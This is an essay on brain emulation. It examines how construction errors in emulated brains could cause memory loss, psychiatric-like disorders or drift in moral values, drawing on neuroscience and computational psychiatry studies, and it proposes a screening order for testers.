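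The researcher known as davidad, whose plan started the discussion, had predicted that the first uploads might resemble H.M. He thought they might still be useful if *factored cognition* works, meaning that people who share no memories can solve a hard problem by dividing it into small pieces. He was very unsure whether it does.

Suppose an emulation working on a single problem learns normally for an hour before its errors become serious, so its operators restore it to its original state every hour. In each session it writes notes that take one minute to read, and it starts the next session by reading all its earlier notes. The first session leaves 60 minutes for new work, the second leaves 59, and the sixty-first leaves none, so the emulation can do only 30.5 hours of new work on the problem. Condensing the notes would help, but someone would have to know which details were safe to discard.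 A truly frozen emulation would do far worse, because it would forget the first page of notes while reading the second.

Frozen emulations are more likely to be useful where customers want a particular person and not just a good answer. Someone might pay for a short conversation with a dead parent, or for a famous actor to read a few lines. Amnesia could be convenient for the operator, who could start every session with the emulation rested and unaware of what earlier customers had said. The sceptics are probably right that frozen emulations would be poor researchers, but this smaller market only requires them to resemble the original in character.

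### Competence or character

Patients can lose either competence or character first. Scoville and Milner found no change in H.M.'s personality, although his memory loss would have made most jobs impossible. Their evidence on personality is limited, however, because they gave no measurements of it comparable to their long series of intelligence tests.

Another patient in the series showed the opposite pattern, as her temperament changed but her measured abilities were excellent. She had suffered from psychosis for 20 years, and her surgeon removed the front of the inner temporal lobes, including the amygdala, but spared the hippocampus. Within three months she had become gentler and was no longer depressed. When Milner tested her years later, her IQ was 122 and her memory score was 125. The cause of the change in temperament is uncertain because she was also the patient with the midbrain injury,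 and relief from psychosis can change how someone behaves.

The doctor who thought he had just arrived at the hospital lost his memory and his violent temper, but kept his intelligence. His surgeon had also cut connections beneath the frontal lobes, where damage can alter moral judgement as well as mood. Given these cases, abilities and character are unlikely to fail in a fixed order, because the order would depend on which parts of the emulation were wrong.

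The way builders work could still make one order more common among the emulations people use. Builders would notice an emulation that couldn't follow a conversation and repair or discard it. They might not notice one that was slightly less patient than its original, particularly if it did its work well. Changes in character would therefore probably be more common than obvious incompetence among emulations that reached customers, even if both were equally common at first.

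Experiments on animal emulations could test part of this. Individual flies differ in how strongly they prefer to turn left or right, and the preference lasts for days. If researchers had a faithful emulation of one fly, they could remove more and more of its synapses and see whether it lost its turning preference before it lost the ability to walk towards food. They could then repeat the experiment with a wrong receptor or a missing neuromodulator. The 2023 discussion includes a simpler test of memory, in which researchers would teach a worm where to forage, emulate it, and see whether the emulation remembers.

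Animal results can mislead, though. According to *Memory, modelling and Marr*, researchers tried to reproduce H.M.'s amnesia in rats and monkeys soon after his case became known, but largely failed because animals with a damaged hippocampus still learned the tasks. *Role of the Primate Perirhinal Cortex in Memory and Emotional Regulation* reports that later studies in monkeys found the human pattern of lost recognition memory and preserved skills. An emulated mouse might learn every maze its testers gave it and still have a memory defect that would disable a person.

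## Screening for psychiatric-like disorders

An emulation with normal abilities could still be mentally ill. Krzanowski and Krzanowski, a philosopher and a psychiatrist, argue that an emulation of a healthy person would be as prone to mental disorder as that person was, because all mental functions are functions of the brain, human brains are prone to mental disorder, and an emulation reproduces all of its original's brain functions. As evidence that human brains are prone to disorder, they cite figures showing that 21% of American adults experienced mental illness in 2020, and 5.6% serious mental illness.

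The argument is valid, but it applies only to emulations good enough to reproduce a whole mind. It also doesn't show how often such emulations would become ill, because illness depends partly on what happens to a person. An emulation would never drink alcohol or catch an infection, but it might have to get used to having no body. Krzanowski and Krzanowski mention flaws in construction and then set them aside, but these are the more important source of disorder for crude emulations.

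*Computational psychiatry*, the study of mental disorders through mathematical models of neural circuits, inference and learning, gives some idea of what flaws in a brain emulation might do. Researchers in the field often change one property of a model of a healthy circuit and see whether something like a symptom appears. Someone building an emulation could make the same change by accident. Each model therefore suggests an error to look for, but the suggestion is only as reliable as the evidence that the model describes real patients.

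### Runaway excitation

Suppose each spike in a network causes g further spikes on average. Ten spikes from outside then produce 10g more, which produce 10g² more, and so on, for a total of 10/(1 − g) as long as g is below 1. If g is 0.9, the total is 100 spikes. If every excitatory synapse is 10% too strong and g rises in proportion, g becomes 0.99 and the total is 1,000. If the synapses are 12% too strong, g exceeds 1 and activity grows until something stops it. In a healthy brain, inhibition rises along with excitation and prevents this growth.

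In a seizure, inhibition fails to control excitation, and large groups of neurons fire together. Drugs that block GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, can cause seizures, and doctors treat seizures with drugs that strengthen GABA's effect. Milder imbalances may have other effects. *Modulatory effects of inhibition on persistent activity in a cortical microcircuit model* (Konstantoudaki, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2014) lists schizophrenia and autism alongside epilepsy as conditions in which researchers have found an abnormal ratio of excitation to inhibition.

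An emulation might have seizures if its builders mislabelled a class of inhibitory cells or gave inhibitory synapses the wrong receptors. Most human seizures stop by themselves within a few minutes, partly because intense firing changes the chemistry around the neurons in ways that quieten them. In an emulation that left out this chemistry, seizures might last longer or not stop at all.

Testers might mistake a small seizure in an emulation for a psychiatric symptom, though they would easily notice one across the whole brain. In people, a seizure confined to part of the temporal lobe can cause sudden fear or déjà vu without convulsions. An emulation that reported brief attacks of dread might therefore have a fault in one small region.

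### How a circuit holds a thought

Working memory seems to need feedback that is strong enough to keep a pattern of activity going but too weak to start one by itself. A model with a single equation shows how narrow this balance can be. Let r be the activity of a group of neurons, from 0 (silent) to 1 (firing as fast as they can). The group excites itself with strength w, so its activity at the next step is f(wr), where

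f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 0.5))).

This function is S-shaped. It is close to 0 for weak input, one half when x is 0.5, and close to 1 for strong input. Activity stays constant when r = f(wr).

If w is 1, three values of r satisfy this equation: 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. The low and high values are attractors, so activity returns to them after a small disturbance. The middle value is a threshold. A stimulus that pushes activity above 0.5 switches the group on, and the group stays on after the stimulus ends, which stores a memory that the stimulus occurred.

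If w is only 0.6, the high state no longer exists. Activity that starts at 0.99 falls to 0.72, then 0.34, 0.05 and 0.01, and the memory is lost within four steps.

If w is 1.6, both states still exist but the threshold falls to about 0.24, so noise can switch the group on without a stimulus. The circuit would then repeatedly store memories of things that had not happened. Suppose each jolt of noise changes r by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that one jolt will switch on a quiet group is about 1 in 100 when w is 1.6, compared with about 1 in 2.4 million when w is 1.

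| Feedback strength w | Stable activity | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.01 only | None | Holds nothing in memory |
| 0.85 | 0.01 and 0.96 | 0.67 | Holds a memory, but noise can erase it |
| 1 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.50 | Holds a memory securely |
| 1.6 | 0.01 and 1.00 | 0.24 | Noise can start activity without a stimulus |

The row for 0.85 may matter most to testers, because this circuit would pass a short test but often fail when it had to hold a memory for longer. Each jolt has about a 1 in 500 chance of erasing the memory.

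The equation leaves out nearly everything about real neurons, and w combines the effects of excitation and inhibition in one number. Still, there is good evidence that brains hold some thoughts in roughly this way. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* reports that errors are more likely on trials where persistent firing is weaker. However, researchers have mainly studied working memory in the prefrontal cortex, and it also involves other regions.

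### Weakened inhibition

*Linking Microcircuit Dysfunction to Cognitive Impairment* (Murray, Anticevic and colleagues, 2012) studied a more realistic circuit with 2,048 pyramidal cells and 512 inhibitory cells. The pyramidal cells form a ring, and each responds most strongly to a particular direction. When the circuit stores the location of a flash of light, a bump of activity persists at the matching point on the ring, and inhibition keeps the bump narrow.

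The researchers then made the inhibitory cells 3.25% less sensitive to excitation by reducing the current through their NMDA receptors, which respond to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. The circuit still held a memory, but the bump became wider. Noise moved it around the ring more quickly, so the remembered location lost accuracy faster. A distracting flash about 90 degrees away, which the normal circuit ignored, now pulled the memory towards it.

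Larger changes produced both failures in the simple model. When inhibition was too weak, bumps appeared at random places with no stimulus. When the pyramidal cells excited one another too weakly, the bump collapsed and the memory was lost.

Murray and colleagues also tested the model by giving healthy volunteers ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors. The volunteers memorised two or four locations, waited 16 seconds, and judged whether a new dot matched any of them. On ketamine, they wrongly accepted more dots near a remembered location but not significantly more dots far from one. The model had predicted this pattern, because a wider bump overlaps nearby locations.

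A separate laboratory then ran a stricter test, reported in *Refining the Empirical Constraints on Computational Models of Spatial Working Memory* (Gold, Bansal and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked 41 people with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder and 32 healthy people to remember a single location for up to eight seconds. The spread of the patients' answers grew by 0.40 degrees per second, compared with 0.24 for the healthy people. Distractors 50 and 90 degrees away also pulled the patients' answers more strongly. Patients whose memories drifted faster tended to be more distractible, as the model had predicted.

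The model had not predicted that distractors only 20 degrees away would push the patients' answers in the opposite direction. Patients on higher doses of antipsychotic medication also drifted faster, so some of the difference may have come from the medication or from the more severe illness that led doctors to prescribe it. The test supported the model's central idea, but the model is incomplete.

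An emulation could have the same problem if its builders underestimated the NMDA receptors on one class of inhibitory cell. But other errors could look similar. *Myelin dystrophy impairs signal transmission and working memory in a multiscale model* describes a network of 20,000 neurons whose working memory suffered when damage to the axons' insulation stopped some spikes from arriving. In *Maintenance of delay-period activity in working memory task*, networks with fixed synaptic strengths that differed only in their random wiring fell into two groups, which held memories for different lengths of time. Builders who replaced missing wiring with random connections of the right average density might therefore get a good memory or a bad one by luck.

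### Unstable attractors

Psychiatrists divide the symptoms of schizophrenia into three groups. Cognitive symptoms include poor attention and working memory, negative symptoms include flattened emotion and lack of motivation, and positive symptoms include hallucinations and delusions. Loh, Rolls and Deco (2007), in *A Dynamical Systems Hypothesis of Schizophrenia*, propose that all three can arise from attractors that are too easy to leave.

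Their model has a quiet state, in which neurons fire about twice a second, and memory states, in which a selected group fires about 30 times a second. When they reduced NMDA currents by 4.5%, the memory states became much less stable and the neurons in them fired more slowly. They link the lost stability to cognitive symptoms, and the slower firing to negative symptoms if it occurs in regions that process reward and emotion.

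Reducing GABA currents by 9% had the opposite effect, making memories more stable. When Loh and colleagues made both changes, the quiet state and the memory states all became less stable, so the changes did not cancel out. In a 60-second run without input, activity wandered between the quiet state and two different memories. The researchers compare this to thoughts that arise unprompted and jump between unrelated subjects, and suggest it could lead to hallucinations and delusions.

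If builders repairing an emulation stopped its seizures by weakening excitation, and then weakened inhibition to restore normal activity, they might replace an obvious fault with a subtle one.

Other researchers have applied the idea to how people link words and memories. People usually recognise a word such as "nurse" faster after seeing "doctor", but experiments on this effect in schizophrenia have had varied results. *Excessive Attractor Instability Accounts for Semantic Priming in Schizophrenia* describes a network with unstable attractors that can reproduce many of these results. Accounting for such varied findings makes the theory more useful but also harder to refute.

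Direct evidence is limited. *Dynamical system modeling in schizophrenia* (Soydemir, Gauld and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 models of the illness as a changing system. Seven of them, including that of Loh and colleagues, rest on simulation alone. In one exception, researchers fitted a model to brain scans of healthy people and psychiatric patients. Smaller energy barriers separated the patients' brain states, which fits the theory. But the patients included people with bipolar disorder and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as well as schizophrenia. Unstable attractors in an emulation would therefore suggest that something was wrong without showing which symptoms to expect.

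*Restoring Synaptic Balance in Schizophrenia* (2025) supports one part of these theories and counts against another. Researchers fitted a circuit model to data from patients and healthy people. The patients seemed to have stronger NMDA excitation between pyramidal cells and weaker inhibition through one type of GABA receptor. The researchers then repeated the analysis, holding fixed the parameters they could not estimate reliably. They still found the stronger excitation but no longer found the weaker inhibition through that receptor. Instead, they found weaker inhibition through another type of GABA receptor and weaker excitation of inhibitory cells.

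The weaker excitation of inhibitory cells is roughly what Murray and colleagues assumed. The stronger NMDA excitation is hard to reconcile with the general reduction that Loh and colleagues proposed. The change in the results also shows that degeneracy affects models of patients as well as models of healthy circuits.

### Lost connections and imagined voices

The human frontal cortex loses 30–40% of its synapses during adolescence, shortly before schizophrenia typically begins. Hoffman and McGlashan asked whether losing too many synapses could cause hallucinated speech. They trained a small network to recognise words in unclear speech, partly from its memory of earlier words. Then they removed connections from its working memory, starting with the weakest.

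Removing connections from the network improved its word recognition until about 65% were gone. Removing more made recognition worse, and the network began to detect words that nobody had presented. Removing whole neurons also improved recognition at first, but never caused hallucinations. Another team later rebuilt the network and found a similar pattern, with correct detection rising from 68% to 91% before it fell.

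In *Drs. Hoffman and McGlashan Reply*, a response to a critic, the two researchers acknowledged that the model had only 148 units and that its "hallucinations" were limited to one word. The model is better evidence that lost connections can produce false perceptions than that they do so in patients.

Mapping software can remove weak connections in much the same way. To avoid false connections, modellers may count two neurons as connected only if they share several synapses. Soydemir and colleagues put the loss at which the model hallucinates at more than 40%. Software missed a far smaller share of synapses in the mouse reconstruction, but missed synapses and a strict filter together could bring an emulation closer to that threshold.

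*Auditory hallucinations, network connectivity, and schizophrenia (2005)* reports that speech-processing networks process information better when their connectivity is just above the level at which hallucinations begin. Builders who tune an emulation by search, keeping whichever version understands speech best, might therefore choose the one closest to hallucinating. Testers could check for this by removing a few more of the weakest connections from a copy and seeing whether it starts to hear words in noise.

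### Expectations that outweigh the senses

Many researchers explain hallucinations by how the brain combines evidence with expectation. Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, give the example of someone in a noisy subway station who hears a sound like their own name. In their model, the person adds the log-odds of the expectation to the log-odds of the evidence, which is the same as multiplying the odds. If the sound alone makes it 20% likely that someone called, the odds are 1 to 4. A person with no expectation either way stays at 20%. A person who is 90% sure that a friend is about to call multiplies the odds by 9, giving 9 to 4, or 69%.

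Strongly expecting to hear your name in a crowd is sensible if a friend really is coming to meet you. An emulation that always had such strong expectations, or gave them too much weight, would keep hearing its name in crowd noise. Healthy people do this to some extent. *Errors or Adaptations?* describes an experiment in which researchers led people to expect the song "White Christmas" and then played them white noise, and some reported hearing the song.

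Powers, Mathys and Corlett tested the theory in 2017 with a task that *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes. Participants repeatedly saw a checkerboard while a faint tone played, and pressed a button to report whether they had heard it. Over 360 trials, the researchers left out the tone more and more often. All the participants sometimes confidently reported tones that had not played, but people with a history of hallucinations reported them much more often. A mathematical model of their answers suggested that they relied too heavily on what they had learned to expect.

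Newer experiments have complicated this account. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, tested 447 people online and replaced the checkerboard with pictures of spiders or flowers. People updated their beliefs faster when the pictures were personally threatening. This is difficult to reconcile with some versions of the theory, which hold that frightening experiences make expectations rigid and could thereby explain why trauma raises the risk of hallucinations.

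*Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, from the same year, is more favourable to the general theory. But it notes that earlier experiments disagree about whether people prone to hallucinations rely too much on patterns they have just learned or expect to hear speech in any noise. *The mechanisms underlying conditioning of phantom percepts* compares people who hallucinate with people who have synaesthesia, in whom one sensation triggers another, and finds that false perceptions in this kind of task have different causes in the two groups.

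The theory's main weakness for builders is that they can't tell from it which part of the brain to check. Buck and colleagues point out that researchers have described overly strong expectations with precise mathematics, but usually without a definite biological mechanism. Plausible errors include overly strong connections from higher brain regions to sensory ones, or the wrong level of a neuromodulator that signals how reliable the senses are.

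A frozen emulation could also pass the tone task even if it badly overweighted expectations from its original's life. It could not form a lasting association between the checkerboard and the tone, so it might report very few false tones. Testers would need to use something the original already expected, such as the words of a familiar song.

### Misplaced importance

Another theory attributes psychosis to aberrant salience, in which irrelevant events seem significant. Dopamine helps mark events as important, and too much of it might make a stranger's cough feel like a signal.

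One version of the theory involves learning from rewards. Suppose a person expects a reward of v after some cue and receives R. The difference, R − v, is the prediction error, and the person updates the expectation by the rule

new v = v + α(R − v),

where α is the learning rate. Now suppose that a fault in an emulation's dopamine system adds 0.2 to every prediction error. If a cue never leads to a reward, R is 0 and v should stay at 0. Instead, v rises until it reaches 0.2. With α at 0.1, it reaches 0.13 after ten encounters. The emulation would gradually come to value every meaningless thing it met often enough.

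There is strong evidence that dopamine is involved in psychosis. Buck and colleagues cite brain scans that link dopamine activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, to the severity of positive symptoms such as hallucinations. Drugs that increase dopamine signalling can cause psychotic symptoms, and drugs that block it relieve them. The evidence that dopamine contributes to psychosis through reward learning is weaker. Patients process rewards differently from healthy people, but it is less clear that this causes hallucinations.

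Dopamine may also carry different signals along different pathways. Buck and colleagues describe one pathway that signals errors in predicting rewards and another that may signal errors in predicting sensations. A fault in either pathway could make an emulation report things that were not there, but builders would have to repair different cells in each case. Researchers have mostly tested theories about expectation with perception tasks and theories about salience with reward tasks, so experiments have done little to distinguish the two explanations.

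The explanations may be compatible. *Frontal–striatal–thalamic circuit dysfunction and inferential processing between internal representations and external events* proposes that the striatum adjusts how much weight the brain gives to predictions and to sensations. On this view, giving importance to the wrong things could disturb the balance between the two.

An emulation might develop these problems if its builders gave neurons in the striatum too many dopamine receptors, or made dopamine linger too long after release. The builders might first notice its interests changing, as when some patients on dopamine drugs develop compulsive habits. A frozen emulation would not acquire such habits, because it could not store learned values, but ordinary events might still feel significant to it.

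### Too little input

Even an accurate brain emulation could develop symptoms if its environment gave it too little sensory input. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie on a bed in a small room, wearing translucent goggles and cuffs that limited touch. Most gave up within a few days. They had trouble thinking clearly, and many saw patterns or whole scenes that were not there. People who lose much of their sight also sometimes have vivid visual hallucinations, often knowing that what they see isn't real.

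The subway example suggests one reason. If the senses provide no information, expectation alone determines what a person perceives. An emulation with a crude camera and no sense of touch might always be in this position.

The early experiments may exaggerate the danger. In 1964, Orne and Scheibe put volunteers in an ordinary room but treated them as though the experiment were risky, even giving them a panic button. These volunteers showed more of the supposed effects of deprivation than others who sat in the same room without the warnings. But the students at McGill could leave whenever they wanted, whereas an emulation might be unable to end its isolation.

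The effects of a missing body are harder to predict. Krzanowski and Krzanowski assume that an emulation need not include the whole body. They mention the objection that people think with their whole bodies, but they don't pursue it. Noticing a racing heart may make an anxious person more anxious. An emulation with no heartbeat might feel less fear than its original, while one with a simulated heart stuck at 120 beats a minute might feel constantly alarmed.

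Losing the ability to move does not necessarily cause mental illness. In a 2011 survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed but conscious, most of those who answered said they were happy. However, they could still see, hear and feel, and other people cared for them.

Sleep loss is easier to overlook. People who stay awake for several days can become paranoid or hallucinate. An emulation without the chemistry that makes people sleepy might never sleep, and an operator might not want it to, since it would do no work while asleep.

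### Incoherence and unfamiliar disorders

Psychiatric models are a biased guide to what would go wrong in an emulation. Modellers look for changes that reproduce a known symptom and publish the ones they find. They rarely report all the changes that had no interesting effect or made the network useless. The models therefore show that some errors could produce something like a mental disorder, but not that a typical error would.

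Many errors might simply produce incoherence. In Murray and colleagues' circuit, subtle symptoms appeared only within a narrow range. Outside that range, the circuit either held no memories or became active without a cause. Similarly, a low dose of ketamine can cause symptoms like those of schizophrenia in people, while a high dose causes unconsciousness. Builders would probably catch such obvious failures, so the disorders that reached users would more often be subtle.

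The percentages in the models are also a poor guide to how accurate an emulation must be. A 3.25% error does not necessarily cause symptoms of schizophrenia. Murray and colleagues think their circuit may be unusually fragile, because the same cells must both hold a memory and represent its exact location. Living brains can also adjust to disturbances, although a frozen emulation might be almost as fragile as the models.

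Some disorders might have no human counterpart. Human illnesses arise in brains that grew as a whole and adapted as they went wrong, whereas an emulation could suddenly have a combination of faults that no gene or injury produces. For example, tracing software might merge an axon that carries sound signals with one that carries pain signals, so that a certain musical note hurts. If one region ran on a slower computer, its signals would always arrive late, and the emulation might feel that its own thoughts came from someone else.

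If a computer rounds away every small change to a synapse, only experiences that cause large changes will leave a trace. Frightening events tend to produce stronger memories than ordinary events do, so an emulation might remember its worst moments accurately and nothing in between, which would badly distort its picture of its life.

A checklist of human illnesses would miss disorders like these. Krzanowski and Krzanowski use the American Psychiatric Association's definition of a mental disorder, which is a clinically significant disturbance in thinking, emotional control or behaviour that reflects an underlying dysfunction. Under this definition, the disturbance need not match a known illness. Testers could likewise look for any lasting impairment that the original did not have.

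They might also get some warning. Soydemir and colleagues describe a pattern called critical slowing down, in which a system close to a sudden change takes longer to recover from small disturbances. The simple memory circuit does this as w falls. A small disturbance to the high state shrinks to 7% of its size at the next step when w is 1, but only to 33% when w is 0.85 and 71% when w is 0.8. The high state disappears when w falls to about 0.79.

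In patients, noisy measurements and differences between individuals make this signal hard to use. It might be more useful in an emulation, because testers could repeat exactly the same disturbance many times.

### A screening order

Testers should first check for faults that would make later tests meaningless. An emulation that is having seizures can't do a memory test, and one deprived of sensory input may hallucinate even if its brain model is accurate. Doctors similarly rule out delirium before diagnosing schizophrenia.

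| Step | Warning sign | First error to suspect | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record activity across the brain | Many neurons firing in step; sudden attacks of fear | Missing or mislabelled inhibition | Rerun with shorter time steps to rule out false synchrony |
| 2. Review senses, body and sleep | Confusion or visions | Poor input or no sleep | See whether symptoms fade with better surroundings and rest |
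| 3. Test memory for locations, with distractors | Answers that drift or follow distant distractors | Weak excitation of inhibitory cells | Vary the delay and the distance of the distractor |
| 4. Record activity during rest | Memory patterns that start without a cue | Feedback too strong, or excitation and inhibition both too weak | Adjust each separately in a copy |
| 5. Play noise and unclear speech | Confident reports of absent sounds | Overweighted expectations or lost weak connections | Restore connections that a filter removed |
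| 6. Present cues that predict nothing | Growing interest in the cues | Faulty dopamine signals | Record dopamine neurons when an expected reward arrives |
| 7. Follow daily life for weeks | New fears or habits; slower recovery from disturbances | Wrong plasticity rules | Repeat the same weeks from a saved state |

Testers would have to watch for distress throughout, both for the emulation's sake and because it could affect the results.

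Most of these signs have several possible causes, so finer measurements would help. *Visual Attention Deficits in Schizophrenia Can Arise From Inhibitory Dysfunction* describes a model in which faults in either of two kinds of inhibitory cortical cell, or in an inhibitory part of the thalamus, made it harder to keep the eyes on a target. Each fault disrupted eye movements slightly differently. Detailed records of an emulation's gaze might therefore help locate a fault that a simple attention score could only detect.

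Spare capacity can hide a fault. According to *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands*, mice can recover a short-term memory after researchers disturb the prefrontal cortex on one side of the brain, but not after they disturb both sides. An emulation with one faulty hemisphere might pass every memory test until the other came under strain. Testers could check for this by silencing each hemisphere in turn.

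Builders could also test a diagnosis by correcting the suspected part in a copy, but an improvement would not prove that they had found the fault. Murray and colleagues weakened the excitation of inhibitory cells in their circuit, then improved its memory in two ways, by reducing glutamate release and by strengthening inhibition of the pyramidal cells. Neither change repaired the part they had damaged. A similar correction in an emulation would leave two errors that happened to cancel, and they might stop cancelling under stress or when the emulation's chemistry changed.

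A symptom's timing, and whether it appears in every run, may help show whether it came from the way the emulation was built or from the original person. If a healthy person's emulation hears voices within minutes of starting, in every run, the cause is probably a flaw in construction or poor surroundings. If it becomes depressed after six months, and only in some runs, the cause could be a vulnerability inherited from the original, a reaction to events in those runs, or a plasticity rule that was slightly wrong from the beginning.

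## Checking whether values stay stable

Some people hope that brain emulations would be safe because a copy of a decent person should also be decent. Programmers would not need to define human values, since the emulation would inherit the original person's values. A crude emulation could inherit them only if it kept the person's social emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and motivation, so that what mattered to the person still moved it to act. It would also have to learn as people do, because experience changes what people care about.

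*Value stability* is the persistence of a mind's aims and moral dispositions over time and under changed conditions. Testers have to infer values from choices, and people make bad choices for different reasons. Suppose a man gambles away his rent money. If he has stopped caring about his family, his values have changed. If he cares as much as ever but can't stop, he has a problem with impulses. If he cares as much as ever but thinks he is about to win, he has a problem with judgement. Studies of patients and drugs can partly separate these explanations.

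### Losing guilt and empathy

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, helps produce emotional responses. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people who had lost part of it on both sides of the brain as adults, after a burst aneurysm or tumour surgery. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143, but five of the six had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

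The researchers gave the same 50 scenarios to these patients, to 12 people with brain damage elsewhere, and to 12 healthy people. In 13 of the scenarios, someone could help others by doing something awful to one person, such as smothering a baby to save a group. These patients' odds of approving the act were 4.7 times those of the healthy people and 5.4 times those of the people with brain damage elsewhere. If a healthy person had a 40% chance of approving, one of these patients would have a 76% chance.

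On the other 37 scenarios, the groups did not differ significantly. For example, all six patients refused to abandon a baby just to avoid the work of caring for it. They had not become selfish, and they still knew the moral rules they had learned before their injuries. But they now struck a different balance between saving lives and not hurting anyone with their own hands, both of which most people value. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes a continuing dispute over what this result implies for theories in which emotion and reasoning compete. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* adds that such patients judge actions mainly by their outcomes and give too little weight to intentions.

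People who suffer this damage in infancy may do worse. In 1999, Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal injuries dated from before they were 16 months old. Unlike people injured as adults, they reasoned poorly about moral questions, perhaps because they had never learned the rules properly. An emulation with a fault in the same region would start out like people injured as adults, with a lifetime of learned rules, but it would lack normal guilt in all its later learning.

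Frontotemporal dementia damages a wider network and often changes behaviour before memory. *Criminal minds in dementia*, a 2025 analysis of 14 studies covering 236,360 people, found criminal risk behaviour in more than 50% of patients with the behavioural form of the disease, compared with 10% of those with Alzheimer's disease. The studies measured such behaviour in very different ways, but *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* found a difference in the same direction among 220 Swedish patients with diagnoses confirmed from brain tissue. Since Alzheimer's severely damages memory, this suggests that a person can forget a great deal and still behave decently.

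It is less clear that patients with frontotemporal dementia lose their values. According to a 2024 *Case report*, some understand what they are doing and occasionally admit that it was wrong, but the circuits that would stop them no longer work well, which sounds like a failure of impulse control. But loss of empathy is also a core feature of the disease, while happiness can remain normal or even increase, as *Enhanced Positive Emotional Reactivity Undermines Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* reports. In *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) interviewed a small number of patients about moral dilemmas and found that they often explained even harsh choices in terms of kindness. An emulation with similar damage might sincerely profess the original person's values while behaving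 in ways that person would have found appalling.

### Gambling on dopamine drugs

Dopamine agonists, which doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease, act directly on dopamine receptors. For the DOMINION study, researchers interviewed 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada about gambling, shopping, sex and binge eating. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that the researchers selected patients at random and that a manufacturer supported the work. HealthDay's *Impulse Control Disorders Common in Parkinson's Disease* reported that these problems were more common with dopamine treatment. At least one of the four disorders affected 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of the others.

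The study looked at each patient only once, so it could not show whether the drug or the disorder came first. Other evidence points to the drug. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* describes a group of 103 untreated patients. Of these, 17.5% screened positive for a possible disorder, about the same share as among healthy people, and none met the full diagnostic criteria. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed patients for years and found that higher doses and longer treatment raised the risk. The disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists.

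This recovery suggests that the drugs changed what patients felt driven to do more than what they cared about. A person's earlier personality matters too. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that those with impulsive or compulsive behaviour were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before their illness. The same dopamine error might therefore turn one person's emulation into a gambler and barely change another's.

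### The price of someone else's pain

Serotonin seems to affect values more directly. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers (24 healthy people, according to NEJM Clinician) citalopram, an antidepressant that strengthens serotonin signalling. On separate occasions, each volunteer also took a placebo and a drug that acts on a different transmitter. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which was which.

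People taking citalopram were less willing to approve of harming one person to save many, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that the effect came almost entirely from people with high empathy. The volunteers also became more willing to accept unfair offers in a game where refusing left both players with nothing.

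These were mostly hypothetical judgements, and the drug might simply have made people hesitate before approving of any action. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used real money and real electric shocks to test this. Volunteers chose between different amounts of money for themselves and different numbers of shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. Leaving out a term for people's dislike of losses, the researchers modelled the value of switching to another option as

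V = (1 − κ)m − κs,

where m is the extra money, s is the number of extra shocks and κ measures how much the person dislikes causing pain. V is zero when the money per shock equals κ/(1 − κ), which is the lowest price the person would accept for each one.

Among 89 people, the average price for shocking a stranger was 44p on placebo and 73p on citalopram. With m in pounds, κ rises from about 0.31 to 0.42. In some trials people had to press a key to increase the pain, and in others to reduce it, so hesitation about pressing keys could not explain the results. Citalopram appears to have made people see the harm as worse. But it raised the price of their own pain by a similar proportion, from 35p to 60p, so it did not make them care more about others in particular.

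In a second group of 86 people, half took levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine. People on placebo demanded more money to shock a stranger than themselves, while the amounts demanded by people on levodopa did not differ significantly. This result is weaker than the one for citalopram, but it suggests that an error in one neuromodulator could change how much an emulation cares about other people without making it impulsive.

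### Slow drift

According to a 2026 online assessment of emulation's prospects, an emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules would probably be coherent and recognisable, but its learning, emotions and personality would gradually diverge from the original's. It might also enter states that no living brain can reach. The assessment compares the wrong rules to long-term use of a drug. Antidepressants change people's emotional responses, and sedatives such as benzodiazepines interfere with forming memories. Poor sleep also stops the brain from storing memories properly.

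Some evidence suggests that moral judgement differs in people with long exposure to a drug. *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues, 2012) compared 20 alcohol-dependent patients with 20 similar healthy people and found that the patients more often approved of harming someone for the greater good. But the comparison can't show whether alcohol changed their judgement or people who already judged this way were more likely to become dependent.

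The drug comparison makes the drift seem easier to reverse than it would be. Corvol and colleagues found that patients' compulsions faded after they stopped taking the drug. A wrong plasticity rule changes the emulation's synapses, so correcting the rule later would not undo what the emulation had already learned. Operators could restore a copy saved before the drift began, but that copy would have no memory of anything since.

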